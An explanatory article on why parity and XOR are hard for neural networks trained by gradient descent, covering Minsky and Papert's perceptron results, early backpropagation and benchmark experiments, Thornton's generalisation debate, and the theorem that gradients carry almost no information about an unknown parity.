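# Parity and XOR as Hard Problems for Neural Networks Trained by Gradient Descent

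## What are XOR and parity?

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 if the number is even. The parity of two bits is called XOR, short for "exclusive or". Computers often use parity, for instance as a check bit that reveals when one bit of a message has flipped in transit. Machine learning researchers use it to test neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical weights. Training a network to compute parity is much harder than the one-line definition suggests. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert used parity in 1969 to show a limit of the simplest networks, and theorists still use it to study gradient descent, the method used to train nearly all modern networks.

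The whole of XOR fits in four rows:

| x₁ | x₂ | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The parity of n bits is the remainder when their sum is divided by 2. The string 10110 has three ones, so its parity is 1, and 10010 has two ones, so its parity is 0. Exactly half of the 2ⁿ possible strings have parity 1, and flipping any bit changes the parity. Few everyday tasks are this sensitive to small changes in the input. For example, changing one pixel of a photograph hardly ever changes what the photograph shows.

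Often only some of the bits count. Let S be the set of positions that decide the label, and k the number of positions in S. Theorists usually replace the bit 0 by +1 and the bit 1 by −1, because adding modulo 2 then turns into multiplying: every −1 flips the sign of the product. The parity over S becomes

χ_S(x) = the product of xᵢ over all i in S,

which is −1 for an odd number of ones and +1 for an even number. Take the string 101 with S = {1, 3}. The signs are −1, +1, −1, the product of the first and third is +1, and the parity is even. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, write parity as this product. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, keep the inputs as 0 and 1 and write only the label as a power of −1. The function is the same either way.

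### One name, several problems

The phrase "XOR problem" can mean different tasks, and a result about one may not carry over to another. In the oldest sense, it means the table above, where all four examples are available for training and the only question is whether a network can fit them.

Some authors use the phrase for parity of all n bits. *Comparative performance of some popular ANN algorithms* (2009) uses "generalized XOR problem" this way in an experiment with four bits, which give sixteen examples. "Multidimensional XOR" also means parity of more than two bits. "Full parity" is the clearest name for the case where every bit counts.

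In recent theory, "the XOR problem" usually involves a search for the relevant inputs. Glasgow's *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) uses the name for a task where the label depends on two positions among many, and the learner does not know which two. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) reserves "XOR problem" for that two-bit case and uses "k-parity" for the general one. When k is small and fixed, the problem is usually called sparse parity. The learner then mostly has to find S, the set of k positions that determine the label. The number of possible sets grows quickly: with 50 input bits and k = 3, there are 19,600.

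*High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD* (2022) studies a related problem with real-valued inputs instead of bits, an "XOR-type" mixture in which clouds of points replace the four corners.

### What a single unit cannot do, and a hidden layer can

A neural network consists of units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function, its activation. The activation of a linear threshold unit outputs 1 if the total is at least 0, and 0 otherwise.

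Suppose that one such unit, with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b, computed XOR. The four rows of the table would then require:

- 00 gives 0, so b < 0
- 01 gives 1, so w₂ + b ≥ 0
- 10 gives 1, so w₁ + b ≥ 0
- 11 gives 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≥ 0. Adding the first and last gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0. These contradict each other, so no such weights exist.

The same fact can be shown geometrically, with the four inputs as the corners of a square. A threshold unit draws a straight line and outputs 1 on one side of it. The two corners labeled 0 are at opposite ends of one diagonal, and the two labeled 1 are at opposite ends of the other. Because the diagonals cross, no line can separate the two pairs. *The XOR Problem*, a set of university course notes, works through both proofs and adds that a single unit can compute fourteen of the sixteen possible functions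 of two bits, all except XOR and its negation.

Adding a hidden layer makes it possible to compute XOR. A hidden layer is a row of units between the input and the output, and its width is the number of units in it. One hidden unit can compute OR (at least one input is 1) and another can compute NAND (the inputs are not both 1). XOR is true exactly when both of these are true, so a third threshold unit can compute XOR by taking the AND of their outputs.

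A variant of this idea handles any number of bits. Let s be the sum of the bits, and write [s ≥ 1] for a unit that outputs 1 when s is at least 1 and 0 otherwise. For three bits, the output is [s ≥ 1] − [s ≥ 2] + [s ≥ 3]:

| s | [s ≥ 1] | [s ≥ 2] | [s ≥ 3] | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each extra one in the input switches on one more unit, and the units' alternating signs make the output flip each time. This works because parity depends only on the sum of the bits. The construction needs n threshold units for n bits, as *Per-Node Activation Function Evolution in Indirectly Encoded Substrates* (Claret, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) explains. If only the bits in S count, the others get weight zero and k units are enough. The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) compares two other designs.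 One gives each possible input string its own unit and needs 2ⁿ units, while the other connects small two-bit XOR networks and grows only in proportion to n.

The number of hidden units needed to compute parity depends on the activation function. The ReLU, the most common modern choice, outputs its total input when that is positive and 0 otherwise. According to *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025), a hidden layer of k + 1 ReLU units can represent any parity of k bits exactly. A single cosine unit can compute the parity of any number of bits, because cos(πs) is +1 when s, the number of 1s among those bits, is even and −1 when s is odd.

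In *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, Huang and Li (2025) prove a sharper version of this contrast for the task of adding m numbers and finding the remainder after division by p. When p = 2, this is the parity of m bits. The same two sine units with biases can compute the answer exactly for every m. ReLU networks without biases need a width of at least (m − p)/(p + 2), which for parity is about a quarter of the number of bits.

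Even when a network can represent a function, whether a search finds the right weights depends on the method. Claret and colleagues searched for four-bit parity networks by evolution, using random mutation and selection. The search succeeded in all 30 runs with sine units and failed in all 30 with tanh units, whose S-shaped activation always increases with its input. Gradient descent on a wide layer of tanh units, however, reliably solved parity up to eight bits.

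### How a network trains

In practice, people don't set the weights by hand. Training starts with initial weights, usually random, and improves them using examples. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network's outputs match the correct labels. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves the weights a small step in the direction opposite the gradient, then recomputes the gradient and repeats.

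Ideally, training would use the population gradient, which is the gradient of the average loss over all possible inputs. For 50 bits, that average would cover about 10¹⁵ strings, so in practice each step computes an estimate, the batch gradient, from a random sample of examples called a batch. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Barak and colleagues, for example, trained networks on sparse parities with batches of 1 to 1,024 examples, hidden widths from 10 to 1,000, and initial weights drawn from three random distributions.

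### Why a nearly right guess earns nothing

Suppose the true set is S = {1, 3} and a learner guesses {1, 2}. The guess predicts labels no better than a coin flip, even though one of its two positions is right. In the ±1 form, the product of the true label and the predicted label is x₁x₃ · x₁x₂ = x₂x₃, because x₁ times itself is always 1. The prediction is therefore correct exactly when bits 2 and 3 are equal, which happens for half of all inputs.

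The argument holds for any two different sets S and T. Multiplying their parities cancels every bit the sets share and leaves at least one other bit. Flipping that bit changes the sign of the product, so the inputs pair off, one giving +1 and the other −1, and the product averages exactly 0 over uniformly random inputs. Two different parities are therefore uncorrelated, however much their sets overlap. A learner that checks only how often its guess is right scores 50% for every wrong set and 100% for the right one, so the score of a wrong guess doesn't indicate how much its set overlaps with the right one.

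Unlike parity, the majority function on three bits can be partly predicted from a single bit, which gives a learner something to build on. It outputs whichever value occurs more often, so the guess "same as bit 1" is right 75% of the time and fails only when both other bits disagree with bit 1.

The Fourier coefficient puts a number on such clues. For a function f and a set S, it is the average of f(x) · χ_S(x) over uniformly random inputs, in other words the correlation between f and the parity over S. If f takes only the values +1 and −1, a coefficient c means that f and the parity agree on a fraction (1 + c)/2 of inputs. Three-bit majority has the coefficient ½ at each single bit, which gives the 75%. It also has −½ at the set of all three bits, and 0 at every other set:

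majority(x) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

Any function of n bits is a weighted sum of the 2ⁿ parities, where the weights are the function's Fourier coefficients. A parity has a coefficient of 1 for its own set of bits and 0 for every other set.

### Solving a parity by hand

Scores tell the learner nothing, but the examples themselves tell it a great deal. Take three bits, an unknown set S, and three labelled examples, back in 0/1 form: 110 gives 1, 011 gives 1, and 111 gives 0. Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be unknowns, with aᵢ equal to 1 if bit i belongs to S and 0 if it does not. Each example is then a linear equation modulo 2, the arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0:

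- a₁ + a₂ = 1
- a₂ + a₃ = 1
- a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 0

Adding the first equation to the third cancels the two copies of a₁ and the two copies of a₂, leaving a₃ = 1. The second equation then gives a₂ = 0, and the first gives a₁ = 1. Therefore S = {1, 3}, so the label is the XOR of the first and third bits. The set {2} also fits the first two examples, but the third rules it out.

This is Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for simultaneous equations, and it works for any n. Solving for n unknowns takes n equations, none of which can be derived from the others. Marrero (2016) calculates in *Finding vector-space bases at random* that n random examples provide such a set with a probability of only about 0.289 when n is large. On average, though, fewer than two additional examples are needed. About n examples therefore identify any parity, sparse or full, provided that every label is correct.

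If the learner knows that k is small, even fewer examples are enough to determine the answer. Each one rules out roughly half of the remaining wrong sets, so about fifteen examples would normally single out one of the 19,600 candidates for n = 50 and k = 3. However, the obvious way to use so few examples is to try the candidates one by one, which takes more computation. *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms* describes a compromise, a polynomial-time method that needs on the order of n^(1−1/k) · log n examples.

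### The puzzle

A small network can represent parity, and a learner with pencil and paper can identify a particular parity function from a page of examples. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found that training a network to learn one becomes harder as the number of bits, n, grows. They used a network with one hidden layer of 10n ReLU units, several times the width that parity requires, and trained it on randomly chosen parities of n bits. Accuracy fell as n grew, and at around 30 bits no reasonable amount of training made the network better than guessing.

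A shortage of examples does not fully explain why gradient training fails on parity. Peri, Febbe and Fanelli (2026), in *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds*, trained small ReLU networks on all 2ⁿ possible strings. They prove that ten hidden units are enough for ten-bit parity, but in their runs gradient training with ten units still missed the solution. Gaussian elimination would need only about 32 examples, and fewer than a thousand additions of one row of bits to another, to solve the 30-bit case on which the much wider network did no better than guessing.

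## How did parity become a test for neural networks?

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a machine that computes a weighted sum of the outputs of many small detectors and outputs yes if the sum passes a threshold. By 1960 Rosenblatt and colleagues had proved that the perceptron's training rule finds weights that solve a task in finitely many steps whenever such weights exist. They had not proved which tasks have such weights. Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, remarked that the large perceptron literature seemed to contain nothing on that question, and they answered it for parity. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, built a full theory of such limits, and the book made parity famous.

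### The order of a perceptron

If a detector could use the whole input, it could compute the answer by itself, and the question would be trivial. Minsky and Papert therefore limited how many bits each detector can use. The order of a function is the smallest number r for which some weighted vote of detectors, each using at most r bits, computes the function. AND and OR have order 1, and XOR has order 2.

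Some properties of a whole picture, such as convexity, have low order. A figure is not convex if it contains two points but not their midpoint, so detectors that each take three points as input are enough, however large the picture. Parity of n bits has order n, the highest possible, so at least one detector must take every bit as input.

The proof takes four steps.

1. Any detector on r bits is a weighted sum of masks. A mask is a detector that outputs 1 when every bit in some group is 1, and here the groups have at most r bits.
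2. Swapping two input bits never changes the parity. Averaging the weights over all reorderings of the bits therefore gives a vote that still works, in which all masks of the same size have the same weight.
3. An input with s ones switches on s masks of size 1, s(s − 1)/2 masks of size 2, and in general a number of masks of size j that is a polynomial of degree j in s. The total vote is then a polynomial in s of degree at most r.
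4. That polynomial must be above the threshold at s = 1, 3, 5 and so on, and not above it at s = 0, 2, 4. It has to cross the threshold n times as s runs from 0 to n, and a polynomial of degree r can cross a given level at most r times. So r is at least n.

For three bits in 0/1 form, one vote that works is

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) + 4x₁x₂x₃,

which comes to 0, 1, 0 and 1 for zero, one, two and three ones. The weights double with each extra bit in the mask, and Minsky and Papert proved that this growth is unavoidable: if the totals for odd and even inputs are to lie 2 apart, the average weight on masks of j bits must exceed 2ʲ in size. They also proved that a vote made only of masks needs every mask there is. For 30 bits that means more than a billion masks, the largest with a weight above a billion. They called the effect on learning machines "practically fatal". By their count,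 storing the weights would take twice as much memory as simply listing all the inputs with even parity.

This difficulty comes from computing parity in parallel. A machine that reads the bits one at a time only has to remember whether the number of 1s so far is odd, so the difficulty is different for recurrent networks.

### What readers took from the book

The theorem limits detectors that receive only part of the input. It doesn't rule out a hidden layer of threshold units that each connect to all n bits. The 1967 paper contains a general formula for functions of the number of ones, and for parity it gives the network of n threshold units with alternating signs described earlier. Minsky and Papert called this general type of network a Gamba perceptron. Its detectors are themselves threshold units that can receive input from every point.

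Even so, a cruder version of the result spread, that XOR had shown neural networks to be a dead end. Papert (1988) wrote in *One AI or Many?* that people had read the book as proving the whole approach dead, when it "really demonstrated something much less than this". Papert also conceded that the book misled readers by suggesting that one-layer perceptrons were the heart of the field, and that "some hostility" lay behind the research, partly because Papert thought money and effort were going into misguided applications.

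The book also offered an "intuitive judgement" that the extension to many layers would be "sterile", and called confirming or rejecting this an important research problem. Readers who remember the book as pessimistic about hidden layers are right, but that pessimism was a guess, not one of the book's theorems.

In an undated forum comment, a poster using the name Minsky objects that backpropagation, the training method that later made hidden layers useful, refutes none of the theorems, because nearly all of them concern whether suitable weights exist. That is right, but it also means the theorems could not settle whether a training method would find those weights when they do exist.

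### Backpropagation and the hidden layer

In a network with a hidden layer, the training examples give the correct output but not the correct value of any hidden unit, so it is unclear how to correct the weights below the top layer. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams solved this with backpropagation, an efficient way to compute the gradient, in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1985), a report that became a chapter of a widely read 1986 book. A forward pass computes the network's output for an example. A backward pass then starts from the output error and computes an error signal for each hidden unit by adding up the error signals of the units it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight, and multiplying the sum by the slope of the hidden unit's activation function. Each weight changes in proportion to the product of the error signal of the unit it feeds and the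 activity of the unit it comes from.

The procedure needs activation functions with a usable slope, which a threshold unit lacks, so they used the logistic function, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. It also needs random starting weights, because hidden units that start out identical receive identical error signals, stay identical, and are no better than a single unit.

XOR was their first demonstration because it was the classic problem that requires hidden units. They trained networks on it hundreds of times, some with two hidden units and some with one hidden unit plus direct connections from the inputs to the output. One run with a single hidden unit reached a solution after 558 sweeps through the four cases. Only two runs failed, both with two hidden units, and both ended in the same local minimum, a point where any small change to the weights increases the loss even though better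 solutions exist elsewhere. The network answered 00 and 10 correctly but gave 0.5 for 01 and 11, because the two hidden units' effects on the output cancelled whenever the second input was on. With a learning rate (step size) of 0.25, it was still stuck after 6,587 presentations of each case, but a rate of 0.5 or more got it out.

Yves Chauvin, a student in the laboratory, measured how the number of hidden units and the learning rate affected the time a network took to learn XOR. Learning took about 245 presentations on average with two hidden units and about 120 with 32. With eight hidden units, raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.75 cut the average from about 450 presentations to 68, and larger rates made training unstable.

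Rumelhart and colleagues then trained networks on parities of two to eight bits. A network with four inputs and four hidden units solved four-bit parity after 2,825 presentations of each of the sixteen cases, and the trained hidden units turned out to be counting:

| Ones in the input | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1111 | 0 |
| 1 | 1011 | 1 |
| 2 | 1010 | 0 |
| 3 | 0010 | 1 |
| 4 | 0000 | 0 |

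Each extra 1 in the input switches off one more hidden unit. This is a mirror image of the formula in the 1967 paper, although Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that they had not thought of the solution before their network found it.

Papert was not much impressed that the network needed 558 sweeps, or 2,232 presentations of single examples, to learn a function with only four possible inputs. He asked whether one should marvel that it learned at all or that it learned "so slowly and laboriously". More usefully, he suggested studying the task instead of judging the machine, and looking for a theory that would explain why learning this function took 2,232 repetitions and which tasks would take more.

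### How training time grows

Tesauro and Janssens (1988), in *Scaling Relationships in Back-propagation Learning*, made the first careful measurement of that kind. They chose parity because of Minsky and Papert's theorem. They regarded a function's order as the best measure of its difficulty, and parity has the highest possible order, so they expected it to represent the hardest functions for backpropagation to learn.

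Their networks had n inputs, 2n hidden units and one output, for n from 2 to 8. Since n hidden units are enough to compute parity, they added the extra ones to make training less likely to get stuck in local minima. Training cycled through all 2ⁿ inputs in a fixed order and updated the weights after each one. They ended a run when every output was within 0.1 of the correct value, and declared the network stuck if it reached a cutoff first.

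Run times for the same n varied over many orders of magnitude, so they made 10,000 runs for every setting they tried at n = 2 to 5. For larger n they could manage only a few hundred. A stuck run has no finite time to average, so they averaged rates instead and inverted the result. For example, if one run takes 100 presentations and another never finishes, the rates are 1/100 and 0, their mean is 1/200, and the average time is 200 presentations.

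They also tuned three settings separately for each n up to 6, because otherwise a slow result at n = 6 might only reflect settings that suited n = 2. The best learning rate fell from 30 at n = 2 to 3 at n = 6, faster than 1/n. The best momentum, which carries part of each weight change over into the next, rose from 0.94 to 0.985. The best scale for the random starting weights hardly changed. Larger values made the successful runs faster but left more runs stuck. For XOR with momentum at 0.94, the share of stuck runs rose from about 1% at the lowest learning rate tested to about 13% at the highest.

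The average training time rose from 95 presentations at n = 2 to 20,000 at n = 6 and about 500,000 at n = 8. It grows roughly as 4ⁿ, since the average divided by 4ⁿ stays between 4.0 and 7.6 across the whole range. Each extra bit doubles the number of inputs, so even a fixed number of sweeps would take twice as many presentations. The number of sweeps also roughly doubled with each bit.

The figures for n = 7 and 8 are the least reliable, because Tesauro and Janssens did not tune the settings there and thought the times accurate only to within 50%. The ratio to 4ⁿ also climbs at these two points, either because true growth is a little faster than 4ⁿ or because the settings were poor. They called the evidence suggestive but "by no means conclusive". If the trend held, 30-bit parity would take around 10¹⁹ presentations. They concluded that learning high-order functions was no longer impossible,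 as it had been for perceptrons, but "still remains effectively intractable".

### Rules for a benchmark

Fahlman's *XOR*, an entry in a collection of test problems at Carnegie Mellon University, described XOR as the most popular learning benchmark in the recent literature. The results it lists were hard to compare. For plain backpropagation, Chauvin reported an average of 245 sweeps and Robert Jacobs 538.9, both with two hidden units, while Raymond Watrous reported 3,063 with one hidden unit and direct connections. Researchers also required widely different levels of accuracy before they stopped counting sweeps.

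Fahlman's *Parity*, the companion entry for inputs of more than two bits, set out common rules. A network had to get all 2ⁿ inputs right. An output counted as 0 in the lowest 40% of its range and as 1 in the highest 40%, and anything in the middle 20% counted as wrong. If a run took too long, the experimenter restarted it with new random weights and included the wasted time in the total.

The entry also contains Fahlman's own results for quickprop, a faster method. Plain gradient descent uses only the current slope of the loss, while quickprop fits a parabola for each weight using the current and previous slopes, then jumps towards the parabola's lowest point. Fahlman ran it on the same networks with 2n hidden units, averaging 100 trials for each n up to 7 and 25 for n = 8. An epoch in the table is one sweep through all 2ⁿ inputs.

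| n | Tesauro and Janssens: presentations | The same in epochs | Fahlman, quickprop: epochs | Quickprop trials restarted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95 | 24 | 5.65 | 0 of 100 |
| 3 | 265 | 33 | 7.43 | 0 of 100 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 75 | 15.26 | 2 of 100 |
| 5 | 4,100 | 128 | 22.16 | 7 of 100 |
| 6 | 20,000 | 312 | 55.96 | 15 of 100 |
| 7 | 100,000 | 781 | 72.84 | 6 of 100 |
| 8 | 500,000 | 1,953 | 172.24 | 2 of 25 |

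At eight bits, quickprop needed about a tenth as many epochs as plain backpropagation. The true advantage is probably larger, because Fahlman used an ordinary average, while Tesauro and Janssens averaged rates, which gives fast runs extra weight. Quickprop's epochs still grew exponentially, by a factor of about 1.8 per added bit, against about 2.1 for plain backpropagation. Fahlman's summary was that the number still doubles, "more or less", with each added bit.

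### The missing test

None of these experiments tested a network on inputs it had not trained on. The benchmark required training on the whole truth table, so it measured how fast a network could fit a fixed list of answers. A network could pass the four-bit test by memorising all sixteen labels, without learning the parity rule.

Tesauro's earlier study, *Scaling Relationships in Back-Propagation Learning: Dependence on Training Set Size*, used 32-bit parity, which has over four billion possible inputs, too many to train on them all, so it used fixed samples. For small samples, the learning time was consistent with a power of the number of examples. For larger ones, it diverged at a critical size that appeared to be related to how much the network could store. Tesauro chose parity because it forces a network to memorise specific input-output pairs, so this study also measured fitting, with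 the network's capacity as the limit.

Chris Thornton, at the University of Sussex, objected to the practice of training on every case and holding none back for testing. Thornton (1995), in *Parity*, suggested that it may have arisen because most tests used two or three inputs, where holding back even one case "seems absurd". Thornton's own experiment, which Thornton (1996), in *Backpropagation Can't Do Parity Generalisation*, presents as the main evidence, held back one randomly chosen case of the sixteen in four-bit parity and trained networks on the other fifteen. The networks had between 3 and 80 hidden units, and each size had 20 successful runs, in which the network fitted its training cases almost perfectly. At every size, the networks did considerably worse than chance on the held-back case. C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, got the held-back case wrong whichever of the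 sixteen it was.

A learner that had picked up nothing would be right half the time, so doing worse than chance needs an explanation, which can be found by counting cases. Suppose the missing case is 0000, with label 0. Eight of the sixteen cases have 0 as their first bit, four with label 0 and four with label 1. Removing 0000 leaves seven, of which four have label 1. The same holds for each of the other bits. Of the three remaining cases that share two given bits with 0000, two have label 1. The only remaining case that shares three given bits also has label 1. The cases that share given bits with the missing one therefore mostly have the wrong label, and the majority grows with the number of bits shared. Thornton's explanation was that backpropagation picks up this misleading association. This fits the results well, though the experiments did not look inside the networks to confirm it.

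Fourier coefficients, which here are the correlations between the label and each parity of the input bits, make the balance exact. With labels written as ±1, the parity of all four bits has a correlation of 1 with the label over the fifteen training cases. The other fifteen parities (counting the constant function as the parity of no bits) have zero correlation with the label over the full table. Deleting one case therefore leaves each with a correlation of size 1/15, always with the sign that predicts the wrong label for the missing case. A learner that added up all sixteen predictions, each weighted by its correlation, would output exactly zero for the missing case, because the fifteen wrong contributions of 1/15 cancel the one right contribution of 1. Any extra weight on parities of few bits would make the prediction wrong.

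### Is parity a generalisation problem?

Thornton and the philosopher Andy Clark used the parity result in *Trading Spaces* (1997) to make a broader argument about the limits of learning without prior knowledge. Robert Damper replied in *Parity Is Not a Generalisation Problem* (1998) that generalisation is the wrong thing to expect of backpropagation on parity, so its failure to generalise there does not count against it.

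Fifteen of the sixteen cases of four-bit parity fit two functions equally well, parity itself and parity with the remaining answer changed. Generalising usually means giving similar inputs similar answers, but in parity, inputs that differ in only one bit always have opposite answers.

*Trading Spaces* answers this by arguing that learners can recode their inputs. Clark and Thornton called parity a pure case of a "type-2" problem, one whose regularity appears only after the learner has re-described the raw inputs. They argued that such problems are common in nature and that people and animals routinely solve them by building on what earlier, easier learning has produced. On this view, the lack of exploitable similarity in the raw data does not excuse a learner's failure.

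Thornton had already tried a simple recoding on a made-up task whose inputs were triples such as "person, dislikes, heat" and whose label was yes or no. Like parity, the task is statistically neutral, Thornton's term for a table in which no single input value makes either label more likely. Backpropagation failed on a held-out triple in the original coding. With a separate input unit for each possible value, it reliably classified the triple correctly with only two hidden units. The same recoding did not help with four-bit parity, so recoding helps only if it suits the rule.

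Later experiments settled much of the dispute by hiding the relevant bits among many others. If only three of 50 input bits affect the label, training can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible strings, so a network that labels new strings correctly must have found which three bits matter. The networks that Barak and colleagues trained on such sparse parities did learn to label new strings. The general claim in the title of Thornton's 1996 paper is therefore false when few bits matter. Damper's title doesn't hold in general either, because if a learner assumes that the label is the parity of some unknown set of bits, Thornton's fifteen cases are more than enough to determine the sixteenth.

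Thornton was right about more than the title suggests. Gradient training still fails on parities of many bits, as the experiments of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed. Statistical neutrality, the absence of any link between part of the input and the label, is also close to the modern explanation of why the gradient carries so little information about an unknown parity. The four-bit experiment can still be read either way, because when one case is left out of a complete table, the result depends entirely on which rules the learner favours.

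## Why does the gradient say so little about an unknown parity?

Gradient descent needs partial clues about the target to choose a direction for each small step, and a parity provides none. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah calculated how much the gradient changes when another function from the same class replaces the target. For parities it hardly changes, so the gradient contains almost no information about which parity the network should learn.

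### The theorem

Let p(x) be the output of a network with fixed weights, and let h be the target, drawn at random from a class H of candidate functions. The population gradient depends on h, and its variance is the average squared distance between the gradient for one target and the mean gradient over all targets in H.

Let G² be the average, over all inputs, of the squared length of the list of derivatives of p(x) with respect to the weights. G measures how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the weights. If the functions in H are uncorrelated with one another and have an average square of at most 1, then at every setting of the weights

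variance ≤ G² / |H|,

where |H| is the number of functions in the class. For the squared loss, ½(p(x) − h(x))², the proof is short.

1. For a single example, the derivative of the loss with respect to weight j is (p(x) − h(x)) · gⱼ(x), where gⱼ(x) is the derivative of the network's output with respect to that weight.
2. Averaging over all inputs splits this into E[p · gⱼ] − E[h · gⱼ], where E stands for the average. The target appears only in the second term, which is the correlation between h and gⱼ.
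3. Uncorrelated functions behave like perpendicular axes. The squared shadows that an arrow casts on perpendicular axes add up to at most its squared length, a fact known as Bessel's inequality. The squares of E[h · gⱼ], added up over all h in H, therefore come to at most E[gⱼ²].
4. The average of those squares over the |H| targets is at most E[gⱼ²] / |H|. Adding up over all weights gives G² / |H|.

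If H contains all 2ⁿ parities, the sum in step 3 is exactly E[gⱼ²], because any function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities. The average signal is then as small as the bound implies, and no other proof could show it to be larger.

The term E[p · gⱼ], which doesn't depend on the target, need not be small. It is the gradient of ½E[p²], so it pushes the network's output towards 0, which is halfway between the labels +1 and −1 and is the best output for a learner that can't predict the label. A network that trains on an unknown parity can therefore improve quickly at first and then stop, because only the tiny second term remains.

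The proof requires nothing of the architecture except that its output is differentiable. Adding layers or units may increase G, but it doesn't increase the signal as a share of G. The theorem also covers classification losses, including the hinge loss, which is zero when the output has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1.

### The size of the signal

The typical size of the part of the gradient that depends on the target is the square root of the variance, at most G/√|H|.

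| Unknown parity | Candidates | Signal as a share of G |
|---|---|---|
| Any subset of 5 bits | 32 | 18% |
| Any subset of 10 bits | 1,024 | 3% |
| 3 bits hidden among 50 | 19,600 | 0.7% |
| Any subset of 30 bits | about 1.07 billion | 0.003% |
| Any subset of 50 bits | about 10¹⁵ | 0.000003% |

Estimating the gradient from a batch adds random error. When the outputs are close to 0, a single example's gradient has typical length G, so the average over B examples is off by about G/√B. This error shrinks to the size of the signal when B is about |H|, which is about a billion examples for a 30-bit parity and about 20,000 for three bits hidden among 50. Larger batches eventually stop helping because computers round numbers. The common 32-bit format rounds to about 6 parts in 100 million, which is the size of the signal for a 48-bit parity.

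This comparison is rough, because evidence can build up over many steps and because the bound is on an average over targets, so a few targets can have a much stronger signal. For example, the derivative of a linear unit's output with respect to its weight j is xⱼ, which correlates perfectly with the target "bit j alone" and not at all with any parity of two or more bits.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network with the hinge loss on parities that depended on about half of the input bits on average. Training failed at around 30 bits, and at n = 30 accuracy stayed at 50% throughout the 50,000 iterations. An experiment on one architecture can't rule out that another would succeed, but the theorem makes that unlikely because the signal is just as weak in every architecture.

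The effect also occurs with real-valued inputs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite a 2016 theorem by Shamir about functions that apply a periodic wave, such as a cosine, to a weighted sum of the inputs. For Gaussian and other smooth input distributions, the gradient's variance over the choice of those weights shrinks exponentially as the number of inputs and the length of the weight vector grow together.

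### Bad local minima or flat ground?

Local minima, an older explanation for failed training, explain little of the growth in training time as the number of bits increases. Rumelhart and colleagues did find a local minimum in their XOR network, and Tesauro and Janssens used twice as many hidden units as necessary to avoid them. But Fahlman restarted at most 15% of the trials at any size, while the average number of epochs grew thirtyfold between two bits and eight, so most runs were slow without being stuck.

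Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues blamed uninformative gradients for the failures they saw. They concluded that the failures did not seem to come from local minima or from saddle points, which are places where the slope is zero but at least one direction leads down.

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen et al., 2026) tests the older explanation in tree tensor networks, which are simple enough for exact proofs. Each node of the tree holds a table of trainable numbers that combines the values from the branches below. With the right numbers, a node computes the XOR of its two inputs, so a tree of n − 1 nodes can compute the parity of n bits. Like ordinary networks, these trees can represent every parity, so gradient descent with imprecise gradients can't learn all of them in a reasonable time.

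They proved that such a network nevertheless has no bad local minima among its minimum-norm settings, and checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics. Many settings of the weights compute the same function, and a minimum-norm setting has the smallest sum of squared weights among them. Bad local minima can exist among other settings, but the restriction is fairly mild because gradient descent with very small steps stays among the minimum-norm settings if it starts from one. From any setting that doesn't yet compute the target, minimum-norm or not, some path leads to a lower loss without the loss ever rising along the way.

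The obstacle they found instead is a region where the loss is almost flat. When every number in every table is ½, the network gives even and odd the same score for every input, and the gradient of the loss is zero. Within a small distance d of that point, the loss can fall by at most a constant times d to the power n/2 + 1, where n is the number of bits. For 32 bits and a distance of 0.1, that limit is the constant times 10⁻¹⁷.

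The exponent comes from counting the nodes that have to change. The tree has n/2 bottom nodes, each with two bits as input. At the flat point, no bottom node's output depends on its bits, and the top node doesn't distinguish between even and odd. Parity depends on every bit, so the output can begin to agree with it only if all n/2 bottom nodes and the top node change together. The agreement is a product of at least n/2 + 1 small changes, so it is tiny when n is large.

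Furman and colleagues proved that this flat point exists, but not that training passes near it or how long it would stay there. They regard it as a possible cause of slow learning, and their model is not an ordinary neural network. I see little real conflict between their conclusion and that of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who thought saddle points were not the cause, because the gradient theorem applies to these trees as well. A region where nearly all targets produce the same gradient looks flat for any single target.

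### Learners that see only averages

A weak signal alone doesn't prove that learning fails. In a 1998 study, Michael Kearns proved that no statistical query (SQ) algorithm can efficiently learn the class of all parities, a theorem that Furman and colleagues restate for their trees. An SQ algorithm never sees individual examples. Instead, it asks for the average, over all examples, of a quantity that can be computed from one example, such as the label times the first bit, and receives an answer correct to within some tolerance. Each entry of a population gradient is an average of this kind, so the theorem also covers gradient descent with slightly imprecise gradients.

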